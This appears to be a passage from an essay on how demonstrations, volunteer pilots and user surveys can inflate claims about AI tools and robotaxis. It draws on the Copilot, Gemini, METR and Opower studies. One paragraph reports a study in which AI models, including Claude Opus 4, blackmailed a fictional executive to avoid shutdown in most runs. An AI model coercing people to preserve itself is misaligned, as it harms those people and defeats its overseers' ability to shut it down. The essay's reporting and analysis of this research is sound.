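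One test used a physical robot to handle car parts, while the other used a simulated body for a range of tasks, and the models were of different kinds. The 35-point gap between the results therefore doesn't show that DeepMind's robot is better or that developers' figures are too high by that amount. An outsider would have to repeat the car-parts task to find out whether DeepMind's figure is too high.

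Even a 96% success rate needs context. If it came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to over 99%. If it came from 960 in 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. The rate also depends on whether dropping a part and picking it up again counts as a success, and whether a person may step in to help. At 96%, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would fail about 40 times. A factory might accept that if each failure puts a part in the wrong tray, but not if it injures a worker. Estimating the risk of rare harms such as injuries takes far more trials than a demonstration can provide.

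### Proofs that anyone can check

The best counterexample to suspicion of public demonstrations comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Although the company had strong reasons to want to impress people, it withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

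The Xena Project found in *and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can verify each step. Anyone can download such a proof and run the check, so they don't have to trust OpenAI that the proof is correct. They still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

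Selection does no harm here either. A correct proof would still be correct if OpenAI had tried a million times and shown only its best result, or had secretly hired a mathematician to help. In the robot film, by contrast, the hidden attempts change what the success means. Selection matters for a proof only when people go from "this theorem is true" to "this model is good at mathematics". To support the second claim, they need the 4,000 figure, which Lean can't check, and they need to know how OpenAI chose the problems.

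Developers can seldom offer a proof like this for safety. A theorem covers every case it describes, while a claim that a robot is safe in a factory depends on tired workers, wet floors and faulty sensors that nobody has fully described. Engineers can sometimes prove a narrower claim, such as that a control program will never command an arm to exceed a certain speed. Such a proof is valuable, but it assumes that the motors carry out commands correctly and that the speed limit is low enough to protect people. Somebody still has to test those assumptions in practice, usually at a site the developer controls.

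Public acceptance is even harder for outsiders to verify. They can download a mathematical proof and check it themselves, but to learn whether a town approves of driverless taxis, someone has to ask the residents. That again raises the problem of demand effects, and the residents' answers may change after a single accident.

### Demonstrations of danger

People also stage demonstrations to warn the public about AI, and they face the same questions. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave AI models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

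The researchers had written the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and they said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. Their figure therefore describes one invented office and doesn't measure how often AI systems blackmail people. But the experiment is far better evidence than a film of one alarming conversation, because Anthropic ran the scenario many times, tested models from other developers and released its code, which let outsiders repeat the test or change the story.

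A public demonstration needs much less evidence to show that a danger is possible than to show that a model is safe. One genuine example of blackmail proves that the model is capable of it, which is worth knowing even if the behavior is rare. A conversation without blackmail proves almost nothing, because a dangerous model would also behave well most of the time.

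## Pilots with volunteers and chosen sites

A pilot should give better evidence than a demonstration, because many people use the system in their ordinary work for weeks and somebody adds up the results. But self-selection can inflate those results if the people and sites that join gain more from the system than others would.

### How large the error can be

The error follows a simple formula:

average effect among participants = average effect in the whole population + (covariance of effect and participation ÷ share who participate)

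Participation is 1 for people who join and 0 for those who don't. The covariance between effect and participation is positive when people who would gain more are more likely to join, negative when they are less likely to, and zero when joining is unrelated to the gain.

Take an employer with 1,000 staff that is considering an AI assistant. The assistant would save 200 of them 60 minutes a day and the other 800 only 10 minutes, so the true average is 20. Staff have some idea whether the tool would suit their work, and half of the first group volunteer for a pilot, compared with 5% of the second. That makes 140 volunteers, and their average saving is:

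(100 × 60 + 40 × 10) / 140 ≈ 46 minutes

The formula gives the same answer. Effect multiplied by participation averages 6.4 minutes across all 1,000 staff, and the product of the two separate averages is 20 × 0.14 = 2.8, so the covariance is 6.4 − 2.8 = 3.6. Dividing that by 0.14 gives an error of about 26 minutes above the true average of 20 minutes.

A larger pilot wouldn't help. With a staff of 100,000 and the same rates of volunteering, the estimate would still be 46 minutes, and it would look more convincing because it would contain less random noise. Randomising among the volunteers wouldn't help either. If the employer gave the assistant to a random half of the 140 and compared them with the other half, it would correctly find a saving of about 46 minutes for people like these. The study would have internal validity, but the figure would be wrong for the rest of the staff.

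Whether that matters depends on who will get the assistant. An employer that plans to give it only to people who ask for it needs the 46-minute figure. One that buys 1,000 licences will save an average of 20 minutes per licence, not 46. If the employer has already equipped its volunteers, extending the tool to the other 860 staff will save only about 16 minutes each, because half of the people who benefit most already have it.

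### Opower's 111 trials

Measuring this error requires sound trials of the same product at many sites, which rarely exist. Opower, the energy-saving company whose early trials illustrated selective sampling above, is the exception. It mails households a report that compares their energy use with their neighbours' and gives tips on using less. By February 2013, 58 American electric utilities had taken part in 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million households. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) asked how well the first ten trials would have predicted the results of the other 101.

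The forecast based on the first ten sites exceeded the average saving at the later sites by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. It was this far off even though the first ten covered 508,000 households around the country and Allcott had enough detail about them to adjust for differences from the households at later sites. The error was large relative to the savings, which the World Bank, summarising an earlier draft of the study, put at 1.7% of electricity use at the first ten sites and 1.2% at the rest. In a national programme, the error would be worth between $560 million and $920 million of electricity.

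Part of the explanation was who lived at the early sites. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers also responded more to the reports. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until other utilities had shown that the reports worked and conservation rules had become stricter. Their customers then saved less, perhaps because they were less engaged with their utility. Many utilities also began with the households that used the most electricity and so had the most to cut. When they extended the programme to other customers, the average effect fell, as it did for the imaginary employer's remaining 860 staff.

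An earlier academic study fits the same pattern. Researchers delivered neighbour comparisons by hand to about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, and the effects were three to six times as large as at Opower's first ten sites. Hand delivery may explain some of the difference, but many products also start with a small study run by enthusiasts in a favourable place.

Each trial was internally valid, and it was reasonable for utilities to start with their most responsive customers. That gets the largest saving for the money when a company can't serve everyone at once or isn't yet sure that its product works. Allcott also warns against giving up on randomised trials, since a forecast from trials at other sites was still more informative than a non-randomised estimate from the site itself. But even with all 111 trials, he doubted that anyone could make an unbiased forecast for the whole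 country, because the participating utilities still differed from the rest, partly in ways he couldn't observe.

The same error can cause deaths. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. Only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates could take part. The operation was fairly effective in the trials, and its use nearly doubled. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

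### Copilot in the civil service, Gemini in schools

Pilots of AI assistants often measure results poorly as well as selecting who takes part. From October to December 2024, the British government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers all twelve organisations that took part. The Department for Business and Trade separately evaluated its own share of the licences in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). In Northern Ireland, about 100 teachers used Google's Gemini in a six-month pilot that ended in May 2025. Google described the results in *How AI is giving Northern Ireland teachers time back*, and the Education Authority, the public body that runs school services, gave its own figures in its *EdIS Newsletter* (2025).

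| | Cross-government Copilot trial | Copilot at the trade department | Gemini in Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Twelve organisations shared 20,000 licences, roughly in line with their staff numbers | About 70% volunteers and 30% random sample, 1,000 licences in all | About 100 teachers at 85 schools |
| Replies behind the result | 7,115 survey forms | 300 diaries | Not published |
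| Measure of time saved | Users' estimates | Users' estimates, plus timed tasks | Teachers' estimates |
| Comparison group | None | A few colleagues, for interviews and timed tasks only | None mentioned |
| Result | 26 minutes a day | From 1.3 hours saved per task to 0.6 hours lost; no robust evidence of higher productivity | 10 hours a week, or a "potential" 32 hours a month |
| Who reported it | Government Digital Service, which organised the trial | Department for Business and Trade, through its own evaluation team | Google (weekly figure) and the Education Authority (monthly figure) |

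The 26-minute figure is based on users' own estimates of the time they saved. Each user picked a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the Government Digital Service averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. Only about 36% of licence holders replied, and they seem to have been keener than the rest. In a typical month, around 20% of licence holders didn't use Copilot, yet only 2% of respondents had never used it. If everyone who didn't reply had saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 licence holders would be about 9 minutes. The true average is probably between 9 and 26 minutes, assuming the users' estimates were accurate.

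There is some reason to doubt them. At the trade department, Microsoft's dashboard recorded an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per user per working day. If use was similar elsewhere, each action would have had to save about 23 minutes to reach the daily total. Summarising a long report might save that much, but help with an email wouldn't. The people who answered the survey may have used Copilot far more than the average licence holder. That would explain part of the gap, but it would also make their answers a poor guide to the time other licence holders saved.

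The Government Digital Service acknowledged that it couldn't tell how people had spent the time they saved. Microsoft still promoted the 26-minute saving as "less time on admin, more time delivering what matters".

The trade department asked better questions. It subtracted time from the savings when people threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. This cut the average saving on a data analysis task from 2 hours to 0.6, and changed making images from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour.

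Its attempt to deal with volunteers was less successful. The department sensibly gave about 30% of the licences to a random sample of staff, but only 18% of the completed diaries came from them. More than a third of the volunteers returned a diary, compared with fewer than a fifth of the people picked at random. Random allocation had partly removed self-selection among licence holders, but the uneven response rates reintroduced it into the results. The evaluators found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups and decided not to adjust their figures. This finding is weak reassurance, because it depends on about 54 people who had themselves chosen to reply.

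The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes on average, while the others took more than 41. In Excel, the Copilot users were slower and less accurate, although the diaries had shown time savings for data analysis. With only two or three people in each group, one unusually slow worker could have produced either result. The department advised caution and warned that its findings weren't comparable with other departments'. Its evaluation suggests what the larger survey could have missed, but doesn't prove that the 26-minute figure is wrong.

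The evidence from Northern Ireland is weaker. Ten hours a week is about 43 hours a month, a third more than the Education Authority's figure for the same pilot, which the authority itself called "potential". Neither organiser explained how the teachers came to take part. The pilot finished with what the Education Authority called a celebration event, and its staff later presented the results at a Google conference in Madrid and at Google's offices in New York.

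In May 2026, the Department of Education's *Givan announces roll out of AI tools and training* (2026) promised £10.7 million for AI licences for every teacher in Northern Ireland. The minister cited an independent review of teacher workload, but the pilots also helped to promote the programme to schools. The Education Authority's *EdIS Newsletter* (2026) reports that the authority shared lessons from the pilots with head teachers at launch conferences run with Microsoft. *AI in NI schools* (2026), an article on the local politics site Slugger O'Toole, objected that the authority's announcement relied on one supplier-funded study of Copilot, which recorded what participants believed rather than what pupils learnt.

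Almost 97% of the teachers in the Gemini pilot said it had eased their workload. In a survey of 1,033 British teachers, 51% of those who used AI said the same of AI, and only 35% worked fewer hours (Government Technology, *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*). One in ten said AI had added to their workload (Kenney, 2026, *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*). Selection needn't explain the whole gap, because the survey covered many tools and most of its teachers presumably had less support than those in the pilot. Some teachers in the pilot may also have told the organisers what they wanted to hear.

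A randomised trial gives a more modest estimate of the time AI can save teachers. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* describes an evaluation by outside researchers of Aila, Oak National Academy's lesson planner, with 464 teachers in 108 schools. Teachers with Aila spent 49 minutes less a week on planning and preparing resources than the comparison group, which spent 3 hours 19 minutes. The comparison group could use other AI tools, which may have narrowed the difference, and Gemini helped with many jobs besides planning. But even a tool that did all of these teachers' planning would have saved only about a third of Google's ten hours. Use of Aila also declined during the ten weeks, so a shorter pilot might have produced more favourable results.

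### When the keenest people stay out

Selection also affects independent research, where it can push results in the opposite direction. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, and the programmers had substantially overestimated how much it would speed them up. Their overestimate is another reason to distrust the time savings that users report in pilots.

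METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. More programmers refused to take part than in the first experiment because they didn't want to do half their work without AI (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some programmers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more programmers to refuse.

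In the raw results, AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first study and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were those for which AI helped most, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much larger.

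The covariance in the formula is negative here. Suppose researchers asked the imaginary employer's staff to give up the assistant for half their tasks, and a fifth of the people who save an hour agreed, along with half of the others. The study would find an average saving of less than 15 minutes instead of 20. Enthusiasts join pilots that offer a new tool but avoid experiments that take away one they already use. METR expects this avoidance to grow as AI improves, so sound comparison groups may become harder to find as companies make larger claims.

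A developer could use this argument to dismiss any disappointing result from outsiders, so it is worth considering only with evidence about who refused and why. METR had that evidence because it surveyed its participants, and it reported the problem alongside its results.

### Which corrections work

The most useful correction is to invite people at random from everyone who might eventually get the product, then compare all those invited, including those who ignore the invitation, with all those not invited. If the imaginary employer did this and 14% of the invited staff took up the assistant, as before, the invited group would save an average of 6.4 minutes a day, which is the effect of offering the tool. Dividing that by 14% gives the 46 minutes saved by the people who use it, provided that the invitation changes nothing else and the uninvited can't get the tool. To find the 20-minute average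 for all staff instead, the employer would have to get nearly everyone it invited to use the assistant, perhaps by making it part of the job during the pilot.

Researchers can choose sites in the same way, by drawing them from a list of all the places where the product might go, but sites can refuse. According to Allcott, researchers setting up an evaluation of American job training under a 1982 law approached 200 training centres, and only 16 eventually agreed. If researchers list the sites that refused, with whatever they know about them, readers can at least judge how unusual the remaining sites might be.

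A waiting list can provide a comparison group when everyone in a pilot is a volunteer. The organiser draws lots for who gets the product first and compares those people with the ones still waiting. Everyone gets the product in the end, so keen people have less reason to refuse the draw. The departments in the Copilot trial could have done this with almost no extra work, because some licences didn't reach staff until the end of the first month anyway. Drawing lots for the order would have given them a comparison group for a few weeks. The result would still apply only to volunteers, and the comparison would end once the last person received a licence. People may also use another AI tool while they wait.

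Counting refusals and drop-outs shows how large the error could be, though it doesn't remove it. A pilot report should give how many people the organisers approached and how many of them joined, used the product and answered the questions. Readers can then work out a worst case, such as the 9 minutes in the Copilot trial. Organisers can do even better by taking a random sample of the people who didn't reply and trying hard to reach them, because a few dozen answers from that group can be more useful than another thousand from enthusiasts.

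METR is considering several changes to its design, some of which would trade one kind of selection for another. Giving programmers a fixed task would stop them holding back the tasks where AI helps most, but the researchers would then choose the work. Assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or nothing would also stop them picking tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. Shorter experiments with higher pay look more promising, because people may accept a few days without AI if they are well paid.

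Adjusting the results for age, grade or profession is common, but it corrects only for differences the organisers have recorded. If the two groups at the imaginary employer had the same mix of ages and grades, the adjusted figure would still be 46 minutes. Allcott's adjusted forecast was still too high, even though he had data on hundreds of thousands of households, far more than most employers will have about their staff. Comparing volunteers with colleagues who chose not to volunteer can make the estimate less accurate, because the two groups may have worked at different speeds before the pilot began.

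## What users say about a pilot, and whether it shows public acceptance

Inviting people at random solves the problem of who takes part in a pilot, but the organisers still depend on what those people tell them. Demand effects can distort the answers, and so can novelty effects, in which people prefer a product because it is new or is described as new. Researchers have measured both effects by asking people to compare products that were secretly identical.

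### Identical products, different answers

In the summer of 2011, researchers in Bangalore stopped auto rickshaws, the city's three-wheeled taxis, and asked the drivers to watch a short music video on two smartphones. The interviewer pointed to one phone and said that it used "my new player", though the phones, players and clips were the same. *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports such interviews with 450 men, who were either drivers or students at an elite scientific institute.

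Of the 200 men who saw identical clips, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other (a ratio of 2.5 to 1), and 56 correctly said the clips looked the same. The ratio was 5 to 1 when a foreign researcher questioned drivers through a translator, and about 2 to 1 when an Indian researcher who had grown up in the neighbourhood questioned them alone.

Dell and colleagues then made one clip visibly worse, with a much lower resolution and half as many frames per second. When the interviewer said neither phone was hers, 38 of 50 drivers chose the sharp clip and 4 chose the blurred one. When the foreign interviewer said the blurred clip was hers, 27 of 50 chose it and 19 chose the sharp one. The lead of 27 to 19 could be chance, so the drivers as a group may not have favoured the worse clip, but the jump from 4 to 27 is far too big to be chance. Students were harder to sway, with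 10 of 50 choosing the blurred clip when it was the interviewer's, up from 1.

One student, who had watched two identical clips, told the interviewer "You are having a better frame rate" and explained how this reduced the blur. Dell and colleagues concluded that participants seemed genuinely to believe in the difference and to have found reasons for it. A pilot participant's testimonial can therefore be sincere and detailed but wrong.

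Labelling a product "new" can make people prefer it, even when nobody claims to have made it. In *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and in whether they were labelled old or new. Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" one. Ratings differed much less, with the "new" search engine scoring at most 7.1% higher. People also made slightly fewer mistakes with the "new" devices, including 9.7% fewer misses with the mouse, perhaps because they took more care. People who were keen on technology were no less susceptible to the bias. Some participants may have assumed that the researchers had made the "new" version, in which case part of the novelty effect was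 a demand effect.

### Why other experiments found less

Economists have usually found weaker demand effects, even when they tried to create them. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, used eleven standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. They told some participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to give more than usual, and told others that they expected less. If the ordinary wish to please is weaker than these hints, undistorted behaviour must lie between the two groups, and demand effects can distort the results by no more than the gap between them.

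That gap averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which would put a typical person in the "more" group at about the 55th percentile of the "less" group. In most tasks, the difference could have been due to chance. Explicit requests had a bigger effect. When de Quidt and colleagues told people "You will do us a favor" by giving more or less, the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations, which would put the typical person at about the 73rd percentile. The gap ranged from 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations across tasks.

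*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could use such requests to fake a result. In one task, students said how much they would pay for a one-in-ten chance of winning $10. The chance is worth $1 on average, but people typically offer more. Students whom the researchers had asked, as a favour, to offer less still offered $1.74. Across the experiments, these requests never hid or reversed a real effect, but they did produce a false one in large online samples when the true effect was zero.

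Users' politeness is unlikely to change a pilot's conclusion if the AI assistant really saves them an hour a day, but it could cause an assistant that makes no difference to look useful, especially in a large pilot.

An AI label can also raise users' expectations without changing much else. For *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse. They told the students in one round that a machine-learning model was smoothing their movements, and in another that a hand sensor was adjusting the mouse to their heart rate and sweat. They staged a small setup error to make the story convincing, and none of the students suspected a trick.

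Before the test, students expected to do much better with the "AI" mice than with the plain one, scoring their chances at about 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.6. Afterwards, they didn't rate the AI versions as significantly easier to use or less tiring, and they were no faster or more accurate with them. Yet in interviews many described the mouse with the supposed model as "smoother" or "faster", and one was pleased not to have to make such large hand movements.

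This study was too small to rule out modest effects. Students missed 8.2% of targets with that version of the mouse and 9.0% with the plain one, or about 9% fewer misses. Ma and colleagues found almost the same improvement, but with so few people in this study, the difference could easily be chance. The sensor version did not show a similar improvement.

### What explains the difference

The experiments disagree partly because they used different measures. When two products are identical, a slight preference is enough to decide which one a person picks, and counting picks doesn't show how strong each preference is. So 77% of people can prefer a product that they would rate only a few per cent higher. Performance is harder to shift because it depends on what people can do. Interview comments seem the easiest to shift, since students who gave the AI mouse ordinary ratings still told interviewers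 how smooth it felt.

The strength of the cue also matters. Telling people what researchers expected had little effect, while asking them for a favour had more. The interviewer in Bangalore gave a strong cue when she held up a phone and called the player hers, even though she also asked for an honest opinion.

Participants' answers can also depend on their relation to the maker. The drivers in Bangalore heard much the same words from both interviewers, but the foreign one swayed them more, and in the second experiment the difference was just large enough to be statistically significant. Dell and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because of her status, her nationality or the presence of a translator. De Quidt and colleagues studied online participants who never met the researchers and played for trivial sums. A World Bank blog post about the study contrasts these participants with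 people in field studies of aid programmes, who may have received life-changing grants and met the staff repeatedly, and may suspect that their answers will affect what they get next.

Most developer-run pilots are more like the roadside study in Bangalore than an anonymous online game. The company presents the product as new and its own, often provides it free with training and friendly support, and then asks for opinions from participants who may hope to keep it. But a pilot lasts for weeks, and people who use a tool every day know far more about it than someone who has seen 21 seconds of video. Earlier research reviewed by Ma and colleagues found that interest in a new technology often peaks early and then declines, so a company should get more reliable answers in the third month than in the first week.

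Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers distance themselves from the product and ask for facts more than opinions. A user can call a tool helpful out of politeness, but politeness is less likely to change their answer about how many times they opened it yesterday. Hiding which product is which works even better. When the interviewer didn't claim either clip, 47 of 50 students picked the sharp one. A software company could switch users between the old and new versions without telling them which they had, if the users had agreed beforehand, but a robotaxi company can't do the same because riders can see that the driver's seat is empty.

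The economists' method would also suit pilots, and it adds only one sentence to the feedback form. The organiser could tell a random half of the participants that it expects people reading the form to be favourable, and tell the other half that it expects them to be critical. If approval is high in both groups, politeness probably isn't the reason.

### Riders and non-riders

Robotaxis are the best-studied case of public opinion about AI that people meet in the street. In three surveys, people who had ridden in one were far more positive than people who had not. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports a survey of 8,567 people. *Trust in the wild* (Guirado, Oum and colleagues, 2026) covers 811 people in the San Francisco Bay Area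 who had encountered robotaxis as passengers, pedestrians, cyclists or drivers.

| Survey | Answer | Riders | Non-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop, for Pew | Extremely or very comfortable riding in one | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone in one | 72% | 21% |
| Guirado and colleagues | Trust the cars to be safe | 82% | 43–45% |

People who already trust robotaxis are more likely to ride in one, so riders' trust may have come before the ride. The same self-selection inflates time savings in workplace pilots. Descriptions of robotaxi studies can still suggest that riding creates trust. When the market research company J.D. Power published its 2024 study, Hope (2024) reported in *Self-Driving Taxis Gain Trust Among Users* that consumers are sceptical "until they have actually tried them". J.D. Power says its 2026 edition captures how exposure "influences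 trust".

If riding changed nobody's mind, selection would have to explain the whole gap in the Pew figures, and people who were already very comfortable with the idea would have to be about nine times as likely to ride as everyone else. Of every 1,000 adults, about 50 have ridden, and 20 of those are very comfortable with the idea. About 48 of the 950 who haven't ridden are also very comfortable. So 20 of the 68 very comfortable people have ridden, or 29%, compared with 30 of the other 932, or 3%.

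That difference is large but plausible. Batur and Pendyala found that adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 and over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. Attitudes toward the cars probably affect who rides at least as much as age does. Selection could therefore explain most or all of the gap, though some people probably also became more comfortable with the cars after trying a ride.

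Comparing places avoids part of the problem because it includes people who never chose to ride. Guirado and colleagues report that 43–45% of non-riders in the Bay Area trusted the cars, compared with 13% of Americans in general. Seeing the cars every day may have reassured these non-riders, but the Bay Area also has many people who like technology, and Guirado and colleagues say they can't rule out that explanation. Their headline figure, that 61% of the whole sample trusted the cars, should be read with care because passengers made up 46% of the sample. If only 10% had been passengers, with the same rates of trust among passengers and non-riders, the figure would have been about 48%.

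In a survey reported by InsideEVs, 56% of women in areas served by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, worried more about the technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. This 13-point gap is much smaller than the gaps between riders and non-riders.

Los Angeles residents have little confidence in autonomous vehicles despite their familiarity with them, since Waymo also operates there. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) found that only 9% of 1,280 county residents considered autonomous vehicles safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport. But only 27% said the same of private cars, so the question evidently draws negative answers, and the 9% isn't directly comparable with the Bay Area's 61%.

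In the Bay Area survey, passengers worried less than pedestrians and cyclists about a system malfunction (45% against 63%), but just as much about unpredictable behaviour by humans. This suggests that passengers learned something from watching the car work, since people who were just less anxious in general would worry less about both. But the same pattern would appear if passengers had always trusted machines more than other drivers, and such people would be among the first to order a robotaxi.

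### Assigning rides at random

Random invitations would separate cause from selection here too, for instance by sending free-ride vouchers to a randomly chosen half of a city's residents. Such trials seem to be rare. The registered plan for one experiment, *When Innovation Meets Resistance*, comes close. It randomly assigns people to read about the economic benefits of autonomous taxis, the threat to taxi drivers' jobs, or both, and then gives participants a coupon for a free ride. This can show whether news of job losses makes people less willing to ride. It is less suited to showing how the ride changes their opinions, because the coupons aren't randomly assigned and the information may change opinions by itself.

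Researchers can also arrange encounters for bystanders. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had 33 pedestrians repeatedly cross the road in front of working robotaxis. This removes the choice of whether to meet the cars, but participants still chose to join the study.

A voucher trial would still have a weakness if the robotaxi company ran it, because people who have just had a free ride may feel they owe the company a kind answer. Randomisation can't remove this bias, since only the voucher group would have it. The trial would need an interviewer with no visible link to the company.

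### When the pilot is meant to build trust

In 2026 the transport company Grab gave thousands of members of the public free rides on an autonomous shuttle in Punggol, a district of Singapore. ComfortDelGro, another transport company, later began its own free service. *The free ride on an autonomous shuttle is not the point* (2026), a commentary in The Straits Times, says in the rest of its title that the point is building trust.

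If a pilot is meant to build trust, a rise in trust shows that it worked. But the rise isn't also a neutral measure of what people think of autonomous shuttles, because the organisers set out to change people's opinions. An excellent shuttle would raise trust, but a mediocre one might too if the rides were free and the attendant was friendly.

A ride that changes people's opinions may also make them more accurate, depending on what it can teach. Passengers learn whether the car brakes smoothly, stops in sensible places and feels comfortable, and they learn this better than they could from a leaflet. But they learn very little about the risk of a crash. Suppose a good robotaxi crashes once in 100,000 rides and a bad one ten times as often. Either will almost certainly complete a given trip without crashing. A passenger who started with even odds on which kind it was should be 50.002% sure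 it was the good one after one smooth ride, and still only 50.2% sure after 100. Real rides are somewhat more informative than this, because passengers may also notice near misses, which are more common than crashes. Even so, anyone who goes from fear to confidence in one trip has mostly learned how the ride feels. Judging the car's safety would require crash records covering millions of miles.

Passengers may also not know what they are judging. The Policy Lab's *Will you let a robot give you a ride?* found that riders reported mostly positive experiences during a pilot of Little Roady, an autonomous shuttle in Rhode Island. But it wasn't always clear to them how often the human attendant had taken over, so some of their praise may have been for the attendant's driving. The researchers also surveyed people nearby, 500 residents across the state, and 1,000 Americans elsewhere in the country;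 held focus groups with public transit drivers; and wrote an analysis plan.

### Approval, use, resignation and consent

Companies and newspapers often use "acceptance" for several attitudes, though a person can hold one without the others. One is approval, meaning a favourable opinion. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called self-driving cars "a good thing", 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. The newspaper's article, as republished by Mass Transit, concluded that residents "have come to accept and value these machines". That describes the 42% fairly well, but they were a minority of the voters polled.

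Using a product shows only that someone preferred it to the alternatives at that moment. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women considered autonomous vehicles safe from harassment or crime, while 13% said the same of services with a driver, such as Uber. A woman who takes a robotaxi home at night to avoid being alone with a stranger may still think it drives badly, so a company would be wrong to count her trip as approval of its technology.

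Refusing to ride can be just as ambiguous. CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* cites a survey in which 53% of Americans said they would never ride in a self-driving taxi, and 42% were still against the cars when asked to assume they were 100% safe. Some may not have believed the assurance. Others may object to the loss of drivers' jobs or prefer a human driver, and even a well-designed pilot of the cars' safety would not address those objections.

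Resignation means that people have stopped objecting because they think objecting is useless. According to the Chronicle's article, critics in San Francisco used to disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. If critics stop doing this, they may have changed their minds or given up, and a company's incident log would look the same either way. A pollster could tell the two apart by asking residents whether they would remove the cars if it were up to them, and whether they believe anyone would listen if they objected.

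Consent is permission from someone who understands what is proposed and is free to refuse. It has to come before the deployment, so satisfaction scores collected later can't supply it. A passenger gives something like consent by ordering the car, but a cyclist in the next lane doesn't. The cyclist also has less reason to be satisfied, because they share the risk without getting the ride. A survey of customers alone therefore leaves out the people with the strongest objections. Only 22% of the people surveyed by Batur and Pendyala would feel comfortable walking or cycling near an autonomous vehicle. *Who moves with the robotaxi*, a computer analysis of what people in different roles write about the cars, found that passengers described good experiences, while pedestrians expressed more resistance and motorists were defensive.

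Bystanders' trust may also have little to do with the vehicle. *A field study of pedestrians and autonomous vehicles* interviewed 32 pedestrians who had encountered Uber's self-driving cars and found that their trust depended partly on whether they liked the company's brand.

A company testing self-driving cars could not get consent from every pedestrian in a city, and if everyone's consent were required, one refusal would stop the cars. Nobody asked pedestrians individually about human drivers either. Communities deal with shared risks through councils, regulators and votes, which can refuse permission, set conditions or withdraw permission later. An opinion poll can't replace these processes, because the company can ignore the result.

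People who like robotaxis seem just as keen as people who don't for communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. Three in four Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey said communities should have this say, and those who had never ridden in an autonomous vehicle were as likely to say so as those who had. The two groups differed widely on other questions. Riders, for example, were about three times as likely to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable.

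### Should acceptance be the goal?

Jack Stilgoe and Tom Cohen argued in *Rejecting Acceptance* (2021) that governments and companies should stop treating public acceptance as the goal. They had taken part in two large public dialogues on self-driving vehicles, and they criticised a common model in which people become aware of a technology, then accept it, then adopt it. In their view, this model treats people as future users when they are also citizens, who may care about the technology's effects on their streets and other people's jobs. It also assumes that the technology is already well defined. If the rules, routes and vehicles are still open to change, an objection can be a reason to change them, but a company seeking acceptance will see it as an obstacle.

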